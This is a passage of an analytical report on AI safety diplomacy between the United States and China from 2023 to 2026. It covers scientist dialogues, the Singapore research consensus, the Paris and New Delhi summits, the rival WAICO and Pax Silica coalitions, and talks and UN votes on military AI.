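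The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, dealt with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The participants expected groups with very limited means to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, published the full text as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It gives the United States and China "in particular" a responsibility for coordination. Under its proposals, governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber ability that require testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. Governments would also share signs of attacks and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

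The London subject suited diplomacy better than the earlier ones, because neither government has to admit that its own laboratories are the danger. But delaying releases would not affect both countries equally. The signatories thought delay especially important for openly released models, which nobody can withdraw, and Chinese companies release more of their best models this way than American companies do.

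### Think tanks and professional mediators

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a US-China dialogue on AI and security in October 2019, four years before Ditchley. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has published its own research reports, along with three on AI terminology. The terminology work is useful because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security," which American officials often treat as separate subjects.

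Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, writes that unofficial talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures (steps that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret). Xiao worries that one government will mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and that uncertainty over which it was could destabilize a crisis. Unofficial talks can explore how each side would interpret such an event, but only governments can set up a line for reporting one.

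Less is publicly known about other dialogues. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization best known for its work in the Middle East, had brought together staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere and Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Neil Davison of the HD Centre, another mediation organization, contributed to Singapore's 2026 research agenda. Mediation organizations know how to keep meetings confidential, which helps participants speak freely but makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to judge the results.

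There is at least a public text on biology, the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington. Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University's biosafety center and a number of Western specialists signed it.

### Singapore's method

Singapore is close to both powers. China is its largest trading partner, and American warships use its naval base. It belongs to the network of safety institutes that excludes China, and it has tested models with a Chinese academy that is on the US Entity List. Singapore works on AI safety mostly through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator where Ong works, and through researchers at its universities. This keeps the discussion technical and lets it continue when relations between the foreign ministries are bad.

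Singapore also chairs the AI governance working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and it ran an exercise in which experts from several ASEAN countries, China, India, Japan and South Korea tested models for regional languages and values. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials describe this work and present Singapore as carrying Southeast Asia's views to global bodies and bringing global practice back to the region.

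On April 26, 2025, Singapore gathered more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes how they reached a common text. A planning committee of eight scientists, including Bengio, Russell, Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, wrote a draft from earlier research agendas. All participants received it and commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised it several times to keep the points of broad agreement. Two of the five writing coordinators came from IMDA. Contributors took part as individuals, so Singapore did not need the consent of the American or Chinese government.

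The participants sorted research into three areas. The first is risk assessment, or finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. This is largely a measurement problem, because a benchmark score can be precise and still predict little about what a model will do in use. The scientists also wanted secure facilities where outside auditors could examine a model without being able to steal it.

The second area, development, covers building systems that behave as intended. A developer must specify the desired behavior, design a system to produce it, and verify that the system meets the specification. A system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification was wrong, so the scientists treat checking the specification as a separate task. The third area, control, covers monitoring systems already in use, intervening when they go wrong, tracking how AI spreads through the economy,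 and strengthening society against the effects.

### Why research priorities were easier to agree on than rules

The participants excluded AI policy research, which left out most of what the governments dispute, including who may buy chips, which companies must submit to testing, and who would inspect them. The list of research priorities places no obligations on governments, so nobody has to check compliance.

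The Singapore participants also argued for sharing the results. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Similarly, the participants argued, no company or country gains from an AI disaster, and some safety research gives little competitive advantage. They called such subjects "areas of mutual interest" and included thresholds for unacceptable risk and some methods of verification.

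Cooperation on AI safety is riskier than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because some safety research also makes models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the source of much of the Singapore argument, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more useful. Joint research could therefore advance dangerous abilities across the field or help one rival catch up with the other. It could also reveal secrets, particularly in tests for weapons knowledge, or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

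Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared procedures may be the best subjects for rivals to work on together. They distinguish coordination, in which governments or scientists acknowledge common views and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they carry out a joint task. By this definition the Singapore Consensus is coordination. Sweden's seismologists collaborated during the Cold War, when they and colleagues from both blocs built and tested a detection system together.

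American and Chinese scientists already write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and in 2017 China passed Britain as American researchers' leading foreign partner on AI safety. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

### The second Singapore meeting

Singapore repeated the exercise on May 18 and 19, 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a fourth area, societal resilience, which the participants separated from control because rising misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes repairing software faster, sharing reports of serious incidents, and screening DNA orders.

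A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have only the access it needs, that its actions should be traceable to an identity, and that it should be possible to interrupt it. It also compares the relevant guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. With this report the participants came closer to rules than in 2025, although they still described the main text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document." They also gave priority to mechanisms built into chips that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. If such mechanisms worked, governments could check some promises about AI that they cannot check now.

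Chinese participation grew between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 participants included Chinese academics and state laboratories but nobody from a large Chinese technology company. In 2026, staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as did two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works under China's industry ministry. British, Japanese, South Korean and European Union officials took part in both years. Neither year's list of contributors includes anyone from the US federal government.

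Singapore acted as a convener, and as a formulator only for scientists. Its drafting experience would transfer to governments, but the American government has not yet taken part in the drafting, so the method is untested on the party whose consent matters most.

### The International AI Safety Report

Singapore's scientists relied on a shared account of the evidence that the governments at Bletchley had commissioned. On the summit's last day, the chair announced an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the state of the science, and Britain appointed Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, and independent experts write the text. The report contains no specific policy recommendations, so a government can accept its findings without agreeing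 to a rule.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The American and Chinese governments both had nominees on the panel for these two versions, and China's was Zeng Yi. In February 2026, China, Britain and the European Union backed the second edition, but the United States declined to. Experts from both countries still contributed, including Yao, Zhang and Lee Tiedrich of Duke University as senior advisers.

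Yoshua Bengio told *Transformer* that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers." In May 2026, three months after declining to back the second edition of the report, Washington agreed to restart government talks with Beijing. Agreement on the evidence may help such talks once they begin, but the two governments did not need it to start. The United Nations also has its own scientific panel.

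### Did governments use any of it?

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, states that the Ditchley and Beijing statements "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations." This is hard to confirm for the Geneva talks because neither government's readout mentions the scientists. People and phrases that moved from one setting to another are better evidence.

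Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Ten weeks later, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, was among the executives who met the scientists in Beijing, and 01.AI signed the same commitments in Paris in February 2025. The dialogue may have made these decisions easier, or it may have attracted companies already inclined to sign. ByteDance's head of research also signed the red lines, but the company did not sign the commitments.

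The clearest sign of the scientists' influence is the China AI Safety and Development Association. In September 2024, the Venice group discussed safety institutes and recommended early-warning thresholds. The association launched five months later and also called for early-warning thresholds. Its most prominent figures, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, had all signed the Venice statement. Singer and colleagues write that academics are among the main channels for policy proposals in China and often advise senior leaders. They also credit Bletchley and a 2023 public statement on extinction risk, which prominent Chinese scientists signed, with making AI safety a respectable subject for officials. But they found no sign that the association had changed how China tests its frontier models.

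It is harder to trace how concern about losing control of AI reached the top of the Communist Party. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the party's leaders on AI in April 2025, warned in July that systems able to improve themselves might escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Zheng did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements, so the concern reached the leadership through at least one person outside the dialogues. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi spoke of losing control of AI, the first time he is known to have done so. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of expert comments, one contributor doubts that Xi meant what the safety scientists mean. The day before Xi spoke, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal had described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

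The scientists' unofficial channel has carried ideas to Beijing much better than to Washington, where they have no comparable link. The organizers of IDAIS reported meetings with senior Chinese officials in 2024 and 2025 but none with American ones. This may reflect where they met, but the absence of US federal officials in Singapore and the American refusal to back the 2026 report also suggest weaker ties to Washington.

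Sceptics can argue that scientists without a mandate only agree with one another, and the overlap in these groups' membership supports that argument. Six of the eight people on Singapore's 2025 planning committee had already signed an IDAIS statement. Bengio convened the dialogues, chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped to plan both Singapore meetings and co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Because the same people were involved, the matching conclusions from these four sources count as roughly one agreement. Governments also have different priorities. According to Brookings, they were the only group in the written consultation before the United Nations' Geneva dialogue of July 2026 to put help for countries with less AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

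The Chinese participants had close ties to their government. Fu spent a career in the foreign ministry, Xue advises China's cabinet, and staff of a body under the industry ministry signed the Shanghai statement. They had no authority to make promises, but they could report what American and European scientists would accept and test ideas that their government had not adopted. The American participants had weaker links to the government in office, so they had less to offer in return.

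Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue make modest claims for it. Sun Chenghao, who also works at the Tsinghua center, calls Track 2 a "supplementary channel" and does not credit it with the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. Extending that commitment to other strategic weapons would first require defining which weapons count, and Sun suggests that scholars and retired officers start on that definition.

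## Paris, New Delhi and the rival coalitions (2025 to 2026)

Britain called the first Bletchley process meeting the AI Safety Summit. South Korea dropped "safety" from the title, and France and India called theirs the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. As the names changed, the agenda shifted from preventing catastrophe to spreading the technology and attracting investment. Over the same period, the United States and China each founded a group that the other has not joined.

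### Paris, February 2025

France held its summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-host. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who outranked the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley. The United States sent Vice President JD Vance, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes his phrase "hand-wringing about safety." He attacked European technology rules as a burden on American companies and argued that heavy regulation protects established firms from new competitors. He also warned governments against cheap technology subsidized by authoritarian states, clearly meaning China.

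Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit's statement, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The signatories included China, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Only one paragraph deals mainly with safety. In it the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise further work on transparency and on the risks of AI to "information integrity." They mention neither weapons nor loss of control. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring proposals to Paris on when a model's risks become severe, but the statement contains none.

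China benefited from this text. The signatories favored open AI models, promised help for developing countries, and reaffirmed support for a United Nations dialogue and scientific panel on AI. They also listed the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the events where they would follow up. At that conference, China proposed an organization of its own.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Vance's speech came closest to explaining the American refusal. The administration opposed international rules that might slow its companies, and the declaration promised "inclusive and sustainable" AI under a growing set of global bodies. The British prime minister's office, by contrast, said it had been unable to agree on all parts of the declaration, according to The Wire's *Paris AI Summit India Urges Global Standards*. The British government added that the text gave too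 little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

Washington objected that the Paris statement called for too much governance, while London wanted more. Many observers suspected that Britain was trying to please Trump, which its officials denied. The evidence fits both accounts. That same week, Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name, which matched its complaint about the Paris text but also suited the new administration. Britain had drafted the Bletchley Declaration, but it did not sign the Paris statement, which China did.

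### What the governments signed in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was far larger. More than 300,000 people registered and over 20 heads of government took part, according to the advisory firm DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, as did the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund.

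Safety takes up two short paragraphs under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI." The governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and agree that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. They recognize the value of technical solutions, suitable policies and "industry-led voluntary measures." The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk." Many of the same governments had referred to "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley.

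DGA Group reports that external pressure seems to have softened some provisions. India's proposed "AI Safety Commons," a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, became the "Trusted AI Commons." The word "inclusivity" is missing from the declaration, although Prime Minister Narendra Modi had made it a central theme of his address. The European Union endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from projects it thought duplicated United Nations work.

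DGA Group does not name the source of the pressure. Washington is the obvious candidate, since it had refused to sign a statement with "inclusive" in its title and had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. Negotiators had made the main concessions before delegates arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that circulated in Brussels on February 10, contains the two safety paragraphs exactly as governments later adopted them. India then delayed publication for a day to gain more signatories, according to the AFP report in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The delay added signatories, but the final text differs from the draft only in small corrections.

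Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda to be "one that is AI-industry approved." Brookings read the signature more hopefully, as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. Neither reading is very reassuring for people who want limits on frontier AI, because the text does not mention risk and signing it did not require Washington to accept anything about risk.

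Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office and head of the American delegation, did not soften his position either, telling the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he welcomed the shift from safety to action to impact but suspected it was little more than cosmetic. He complained that forums such as the United Nations dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear," and argued that a focus on speculative risks protects incumbent companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

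China's delegation to the New Delhi summit was small. Jett and Perlo (2026) reported in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that the summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and that neither China nor the United States sent its head of state. DGA Group found that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were much discussed at side events but largely absent from the leaders' public sessions.

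The companies also promised less about danger than they had in Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, agreeing to publish anonymized data on how AI affects jobs and to extend safety testing to more languages. The wider testing matters because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in another language. It does not replace Seoul's thresholds for "intolerable" risk, however, and the commitments set no new ones.

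Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust." The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, as its delegate, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). One of the two stated priorities is trustworthy, responsible and safe use, which returns safety to the agenda at least nominally. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported.

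### France and India as hosts

France and India each pursued their own interests at the summits they hosted. On the eve of the Paris meeting, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. In New Delhi, the Indian conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion and its rival Adani pledged $100 billion. During the summit, India also signed a bilateral AI declaration with the United States, which promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation," and joined the American-led coalition Pax Silica. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) took this as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil.

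Britain also had its own interests in 2023, when it wanted to become the home of AI safety regulation. That depended on other governments agreeing that frontier AI was dangerous, so Britain had reason to press for strong language about the danger. France and India wanted investment and cheaper access to the technology, so a text about opportunity served them better.

France and India were both conveners, and they were also formulators in the limited sense that they drafted texts. China supported France's draft but the United States did not, while India won the support of both by avoiding nearly everything they disagree about. There is little sign that either host carried proposals on safety between Washington and Beijing, and doing so would have been awkward for India after it joined Pax Silica. Macron presented France and India as determined to depend on neither a "totally U.S." nor a "totally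 Chinese" model of AI. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, asked middle powers to act as a bridge, but between the global North and South rather than between the United States and China.

India's defenders would reject the comparison with Bletchley. An author at the Carnegie Endowment writes that the New Delhi summit made the spread of AI and its effect on development legitimate aims for global cooperation, "not secondary concerns" to take up after safety. Most governments at the summit have no frontier developer to regulate, and Brookings attributes the new focus to their fear of exclusion. Their complaint about Bletchley was fair, but the New Delhi summit also fell short of its own standard of openness. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that critics complained of corporate capture and of civil society groups being physically shut out.

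### Two national plans in one week

The United States and China announced separate AI strategies three days apart. On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race." Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders that day, according to *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025). One promotes the export of "full-stack" packages of American chips, cloud computing, models and applications to allies and partners. The plan also calls for tighter enforcement of chip export controls and for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

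On July 26, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a meeting opened by Premier Li Qiang during the Shanghai conference. The 13-point plan treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. It supports open-source communities and common technical standards, and promises to help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI."

Both plans deal with safety, and on paper they overlap considerably. The American plan directs federal agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, fund research on understanding and controlling models, and strengthen the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The Chinese plan calls for a system of risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. However, Washington planned to do this work at home and with allies, while Beijing invited every country to take part but named no procedure for doing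 the work.

Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, judges that the American plan "pays lip service" to the dangers and that China's likewise invokes safety while advancing its own technology. This is a little harsh on both, because the testing and DNA screening are substantive measures, though neither plan makes the government's pursuit of advantage depend on them. Capri is right that each plan is also meant to sell the country's technology to third countries that have yet to choose their suppliers.

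### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li used the same Shanghai speech to propose a world AI cooperation organization, according to the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi Jinping took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters there. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the United Nations Charter. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, attended the signing.

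The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, but no G7 members. Ten of the 29 countries listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* are African, among them Kenya, Ethiopia and Senegal, although people in a discussion summarized by Brookings noted few African participants. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

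WAICO's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make AI systems work with one another, and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. China has also offered about 5,000 training places through centers run with regional groups such as the African Union, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

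The organization's safety content is thin so far. Its stated objectives include promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, and Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems when he announced it, but no published commitment requires members to test frontier models or report accidents. Chatham House cautions that in China human control of AI effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. China, the host, is also the only member that develops a significant number of frontier models, so rules on such models would mostly bind China.

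The Brookings participants described the launch as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Chatham House similarly argues that WAICO would attract less interest without open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which costs less to run than its American rivals. That appeal could weaken, as Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models.

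### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched the American grouping, Pax Silica, on December 12, 2025, to secure the supply of materials, chips and infrastructure on which AI depends. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration that day. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates soon followed, and then India.

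Ten newcomers, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories, according to Brookings. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so the total depends on who is treated as a member. The group and its associates now include the homes of NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML.

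The declaration sets shared expectations that members will screen foreign investment, protect sensitive technology and keep infrastructure out of the hands of untrusted suppliers, but it creates no legal obligations. Funding is also modest. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The first is for a system at Panama's ports to certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs.

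Pax Silica treats security as a matter of dependable suppliers and has no program on the dangers of frontier models. The United States and 34 other countries signed a separate AI statement from the June summit, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes as committing them to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations." If that statement has any effect on safety rules, it makes them less likely.

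| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and start | China; agreement signed July 2026 | United States; declaration signed December 2025 |
| Members | 29 at the signing, 38 by November 2026 | 7 at the start, 24 by June 2026 |
| Aim | Access to AI for developing countries, common standards | Secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and AI systems |
| Obligations | A treaty, with broad commitments so far | A non-binding declaration, with expectations on investment and technology |
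| Safety content | Safe AI as a stated objective; no published duties on frontier models | None on frontier models; a linked statement favors light regulation |

### Do the coalitions split safety rules?

The case for expecting a split rests mainly on technical standards. If WAICO's members adopt one set and American partners another, a test that satisfies one group may mean little to the other. The Brookings participants thought the two powers might adopt different standards for AI agents, and worried that the coalitions would together deepen a two-sided view of governance. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), Veronika Blablová sees a direct contest over norms and points to Serbia as a European state that lends Beijing legitimacy. But she calls China's bid "more aspirational than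 impactful" for now, and another contributor doubts that WAICO is best understood as a body for setting norms.

The opposing view is that most governments want chips, models, training and investment, and will take them wherever they can. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) argues that Southeast Asian states can draw on both sides "to a surprising degree." It says that Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have stayed out of the rivalry. All three have stayed out of Pax Silica, but Malaysia and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO. By the end of July 2026, seven Southeast Asian countries had signed China's agreement, two (Singapore and the Philippines) were in Pax Silica, and none was in both. Southeast Asian states mix technology and trade deals with both sides, and these do not require membership. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* expects that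 some may keep making bilateral minerals deals with Washington without joining Pax Silica.

The summits still overlap with both coalitions. Of WAICO's 29 founding members, 17 had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier.

Kazakhstan is the one country known to have joined both groupings. It signed Pax Silica on June 25 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) reported that maps of a "new Cold War" then circulated online, with countries colored blue or red by coalition and only Kazakhstan in both colors. Its foreign policy has long aimed at practical relations with all the major powers, and it has uranium to offer Washington. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*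 (2026).

In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, warning that taking part in Pax Silica could be incompatible with membership in competing initiatives. The department had not publicly adopted this position when The Times of Central Asia wrote about it later that month. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, had been more flexible in January. Asked about partners close to China, he said that minerals and chip manufacturing raise "different levels of sensitivity." By that reasoning, Kazakhstan could probably keep both memberships, but a country that makes chips or hosts large data centers could not.

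The second reading is currently more accurate, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Neither coalition has safety rules for frontier AI, so there is little to split and nothing for a third country to adopt from both. But the coalitions do affect where governments direct their effort. Ministers now work in Shanghai and Washington on texts that the other power cannot amend, while catastrophic harm has almost disappeared from the summits, where both powers can amend the texts.

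According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington sought talks on AI in the summer of 2026 because it feared losing ground to Beijing, particularly after WAICO's launch. The timing weakens this claim, since Trump said that he and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May, two months before the agreement was signed in Shanghai.

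## Talks on military AI (2023 to 2026)

The Bletchley Declaration left out military AI, which governments have discussed elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on it in 2023, the United Nations General Assembly votes on it every year, and a group of experts in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit or when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

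### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The founders of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) wanted a broader discussion than the one in Geneva, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). Armies also use AI to analyze intelligence, plan supplies and recommend targets to human commanders. About 2,000 officials, executives and academics attended the first summit. Each summit produced a nonbinding text.

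| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The number of countries reported as endorsing each summit's outcome document depends on the date of the count. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives 57 for The Hague, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while press reports give about 60. In A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published in Dawn. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45.

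The texts became more specific over time. In The Hague, governments mainly agreed that the subject deserved more political attention. According to DW, the Seoul text added the need to keep terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. The 20 principles from A Coruña include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, rigorous testing, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security."

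China made its best-known statement on these summits at The Hague, where its representative, Tan Jian, urged governments to settle questions about military AI at the United Nations and warned them against using AI to pursue "absolute military advantage and hegemony." China still endorsed the Hague text, so dislike of the forum cannot fully explain its refusal in Seoul. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* linked the refusal to nuclear weapons, because the White House had disclosed that Beijing would not promise to leave decisions about their use to humans alone. Two months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping made that promise to Joe Biden. Beijing may therefore have objected less to the promise itself than to making it in a text written by American allies.

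The American refusal followed a change of government. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Donald Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy, which vows that America will dominate autonomous weapons, and a January 2026 Pentagon memo on speeding up military AI. Michael Kratsios stated the American position most clearly two weeks after A Coruña, when he told the New Delhi summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI.

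### The American declaration

At the Hague summit the Biden administration also launched a text of its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published the final version that November, with ten measures. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces it. The main commitments are these:

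- review military AI for compliance with international law
- have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it for that purpose throughout its life
- train the people who use it to understand its limits
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

Most of the measures are steps a careful army would want to take for its own sake, since malfunctioning weapons don't help it. They don't ban any weapons or provide for inspections. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, asked Washington to define the word "appropriate," which recurs in the text, and urged it to negotiate binding law instead of "tinker[ing] with political declarations." The February version also called on states to keep humans involved in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final version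 omits this.

By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*), and by March 2024 there were 54, most of them American allies and partners. The endorsing states met near Washington that month and planned three working groups under Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). China did not join. Tan's remark about hegemony, made at the summit where Washington launched the text, is the closest thing to a public explanation. The measures asked little of China's army, but by endorsing them Beijing would have accepted the United States as the one writing the rules.

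### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly is the forum China asked for. Its resolutions are not binding, but governments have to take a public position on them. Most go to a vote twice, first in the committee on disarmament and then in the full Assembly.

| Subject and date | For–against–abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 (committee) | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained |
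| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general, November 2024 (committee) | 165–2–6 | For | For |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 (Assembly) | 167–5–5 | Against | For |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 (Assembly) | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject of their summits to the United Nations by introducing the two resolutions on military AI in general. China voted for both. The 2025 resolution did little more than arrange informal exchanges of views in Geneva, yet the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing it. This is evidence against the idea that the great powers refuse only demanding commitments. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* presents Washington's two votes that December as reflecting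 the same general outlook on advanced AI.

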